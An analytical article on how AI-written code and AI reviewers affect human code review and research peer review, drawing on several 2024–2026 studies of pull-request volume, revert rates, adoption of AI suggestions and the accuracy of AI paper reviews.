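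The number of defects found per thousand lines can be lower for larger changes even when reviewers miss no more of them. If reviewers report one defect in a 50-line change and four in a 500-line change, the rate falls from 20 per thousand lines to 8. But if most of the larger change consists of renamed variables, those four may have been the only defects in it.

Slow reviews can also have high defect counts even when speed doesn't affect what reviewers catch. Two reviewers might each read 300 lines in 30 minutes and spend another five minutes writing up each defect. If the first reviewer's code has one defect and the second's has six, and both catch everything, the first finishes in 35 minutes, a pace of 514 lines an hour, and the second takes an hour, a pace of 300. The second review would look slower and more productive, although both reviewers read at the same speed and missed nothing.

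Difficult code can have the same effect, because it slows people down and tends to contain more errors. So can differences in how careful people are, as in Baum's experiment. At Cisco, reviewers spent very different amounts of time on the same code. Kemerer and Paulk avoided some of these problems by adjusting for ability and measuring the share of defects removed instead of the number. But a programmer who finds a larger share of the defects still spends more time dealing with them. Telling people to read at 200 lines an hour might therefore raise their catch rate by less than the records suggest.

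### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached the target after ten months.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
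|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request was longer. Naito's throughput constraint describes this kind of overload. A reviewer who tried to read everything in the same number of hours would have had perhaps a third as much time per line. Under the random-search formula, a review that used to catch 63% of errors would then catch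 28%.

Reviewers did not try to read everything. Based on the figures in the table, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while about nine times as many went unreviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it carefully, because sound code needs no comment and an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. There is also some evidence that people took AI-written code seriously. After adjustment for size, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

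Human review of AI-written code has increased in some settings. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects on GitHub and found that, in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

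A few prolific people can also distort such comparisons. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations, including many prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, before these tools were in use.

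### Whether reverts measure missed errors

The workload doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that counting reverts misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

An error leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular pull request and decides to undo that request instead of repairing the code. A crash on the first day may well lead to a revert, but a wrong discount for a small group of customers may go unnoticed for months. By then other code may depend on the faulty part, so a programmer will probably fix it with a new change.

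The revert rate can therefore stay the same while reviewers miss more errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain an error, and reviewers catch 50 of them. If one in five of the remaining errors leads to a revert, the company reverts 10 pull requests, or 1%. If reviewers catch only 25, then 75 errors get through, but the company might still revert only 10 pull requests if fewer people know the code well enough to trace problems.

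Rapid growth in the number of pull requests also makes the revert rate look lower than it is. If programmers revert 2% of pull requests two months after merging them, and the number of new ones grows by 10% a month, reverts will equal only 1.7% of the current month's pull requests, because the reverted ones come from an earlier, smaller batch.

Less reassuringly, the researchers estimate that developers' bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. AI may have helped programmers clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have needed more repairs. In the week or two after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is some evidence against the explanation that new code needed more repairs, but the check leaves out later fixes and fixes by colleagues.

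The flat revert rate also has favourable explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for, AI-written code may have contained fewer serious errors, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. To choose between these explanations, researchers could have experts thoroughly check a random sample of merged pull requests, with no time limit.

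### What developers do with AI comments

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) is a study of a GPT-4-based reviewer at the home-appliance company Beko. It covers 4,335 pull requests from three software projects, 1,568 of them from after the tool was introduced. Developers had to label each AI comment on their code before they could merge it. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% "won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or they couldn't act on it. The share of resolved comments ranged from 55% to 90% across the projects.

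Developers had to choose a label to get their work merged, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" without changing anything. A developer may also make a harmless change because that is quicker than disputing the tool's comment.

The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, about 13 times as many as people did. Pull requests also took longer to close overall, though not in every project.

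| | Average time to close, before → after | Human comments per pull request, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Closure time includes nights, meetings and waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading code. It may have risen because developers were fixing real faults or because they were dealing with false alarms. The study had no comparison group, and much of the data came from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. In the second project, pull requests closed in half the time and human comments fell by more than three-quarters. People may have had less to find after the AI review, or they may have looked less closely.

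Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, applied a stricter measure to suggestions that included replacement code, drawn from 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to the suggested version and remained in the merged code. Developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

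The AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, and developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. The AI reviewers therefore made about five unadopted suggestions for every adopted one, while people made fewer than one. If each unadopted suggestion takes a few minutes to read and dismiss, the AI reviewers' suggestions use up a considerable amount of developers' time.

An unadopted suggestion isn't always a false alarm. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which somebody had replied:

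| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Incorrect, or would break the code | 28.7% |
| Developer fixed the problem differently | 24.0% |
| Unnecessary or already handled | 16.4% |
| Developer said it was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
| Developer preferred another design or style | 10.2% |

The rest were mostly suggestions that developers put off until later. In about a quarter of the sample, the AI reviewer seems to have pointed to a real problem even though the developer rejected its solution, so the adoption rate understates precision. The 28.7% also does not apply to all unadopted suggestions, because more than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply, and nobody knows how many of those comments were wrong. Human reviewers' authority may also explain some of the gap between human and AI suggestions, since a colleague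 can often hold up a merge until the author responds.

Beko's 73.8% and the 16.6% in open-source projects are not comparable, because the first relies on developers' own labels and the second requires matching code to appear. Neither measures the share of errors caught. Suppose two AI reviewers check code with 40 errors. One makes 10 comments, 8 of them correct, and the other makes 60, 24 of them correct. If developers act on every correct comment and no others, the first reviewer has an adoption rate of 80% and the second 40%, even though the first caught a fifth of the errors and the second three-fifths. At work, the total number of errors is unknown, so the first reviewer looks better.

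A code review tool tuned for precision, like OpenAI's, leaves out possible errors when its confidence is low. Developers are therefore likely to act on a larger share of its comments, but even a very high adoption rate would not show how many real errors it left out.

### AI reviews of research papers

The AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence, gave every paper in its main review process for 2026 one AI-written review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which covered 22,977 papers. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score and supplemented at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could then rate their agreement with statements about each review on a scale from −2 to 2.

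| Statement about the review | Average AI rating minus average human rating |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse for AI |
| Contains technical errors itself | 0.22 worse for AI |
| Includes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse for AI |

The pattern resembles the trade-off in OpenAI's longer critiques, but the figures here measure opinions. A respondent can recognise that a review points out a technical error but can't easily tell how many errors it missed. The survey was voluntary and drew 5,834 responses, of which about 2,000 concerned AI reviews. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, so enthusiasm for AI or distrust of it could have influenced their ratings.

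Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. An AI review may therefore add true criticisms without much effect on which papers a conference accepts.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the conference's system by having a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a review from a single prompt. It worked in stages, and combining the results sometimes lost a correct finding. The stage that judged a paper's significance caught 53% of the planted problems of that kind, but only 45% of them were in the final review. The test did not count false alarms.

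*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measures false criticisms. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it had enough evidence. They also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
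|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the best human reviewer but no more often than the worst. Their correct criticisms tended to be more significant, which seems to contradict the AAAI complaints about minor points. One likely reason is that the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so the AI reviewers had more reason to leave out trivial ones.

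That limit also makes the AI look better in the last column. Across the whole study, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms was useful, but the best human reviewer would have given an author about twice as many useful ones.

The judges could also be wrong. Two scientists assessing the same criticism disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time, about as often as the judges found GPT-5.2 to be wrong. These AI models are no longer the newest, so current ones may have different error rates.

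Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from misreading the paper or its field. In 37 comments, scientists complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was there. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines on that correction. Another 54 comments were about demands that ignored a field's normal practice. GPT-5.2's review said a particle-physics paper should publish details that the research team normally keeps within CERN, the European physics laboratory.

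However, the AI reviewers read material that people often skip. One scientist was impressed that an AI had checked the authors' code, and said that doing so regularly would take too much time. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

The overlap between reviewers gives a rough estimate of how many problems they all miss. If two reviewers work independently and all problems are equally easy to find, the share of the first reviewer's problems that the second also raises estimates the second's catch rate. In these papers, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms. At that rate, three reviewers together would miss 41% of the problems.

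That estimate is close to the roughly three in ten major errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, but its assumptions are doubtful. Both reviewers are likely to spot obvious problems, which makes the estimated catch rate too high. Editors also choose reviewers with different expertise, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Many of the criticisms are requests for more work or matters of judgement, not errors.

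### What reviewers say about time, fatigue and false alarms

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. Of these, 77.8% reported an increase in the number of pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

About 65% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if it had a vague, generic description. Half said the same if it was very large and the author hadn't divided it up, and half if it had no tests for new behaviour. If reviewers do this in practice, records of reviewed code leave out some of the work that would have been hardest to check.

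Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written code. For a change that reorganises code without altering its behaviour and passes all automated tests, 52.3% would probably accept it without asking for more explanation if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7% if an AI did. But the question about AI always came second and referred specifically to a human explanation, which probably widened the gap. In Singh's controlled experiment, an AI label made no clear difference.

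Complaints about fatigue are common in online discussions. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts and forum threads, then analyzed by hand how the writers thought AI was changing code review. One person found reading AI-written code for a few hours more draining than writing code for twice as long. Another argued that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in one short work cycle must be "skimming, not reading".

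Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a heavier load could lead to missed errors in two ways. Reviewers may read less closely to get through the queue, or they may lose the motivation to do the job well. Extra reviewing time should help if the main cause is hurried reading, but people who have lost interest may not use it. The paper's sources can't be used to determine which cause matters more. Some are advertisements for review tools, some may be AI-written, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post. Feeling drained also doesn't necessarily mean catching fewer errors, as the breast-screening studies showed for long sessions.

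People also object to the time that false alarms take. A Beko developer wrote of the AI reviewer, "Sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all." Another complained that every fix triggered a new AI review, whose comments were often redundant. In the online discussions, one writer warned that language models can confidently report a critical security hole in a safe database query. AAAI participants described long AI reviews as extra mental work.

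Of the 22 Beko developers who answered a general survey, 14 thought the tool had slightly improved the quality of their code. Others worried that it missed critical problems, and one feared that human reviewers would ignore the rest of the code, assuming the tool would have mentioned any other issue. A survey is unlikely to show how often that happens, because reviewers who stop looking too soon usually don't know what they missed.
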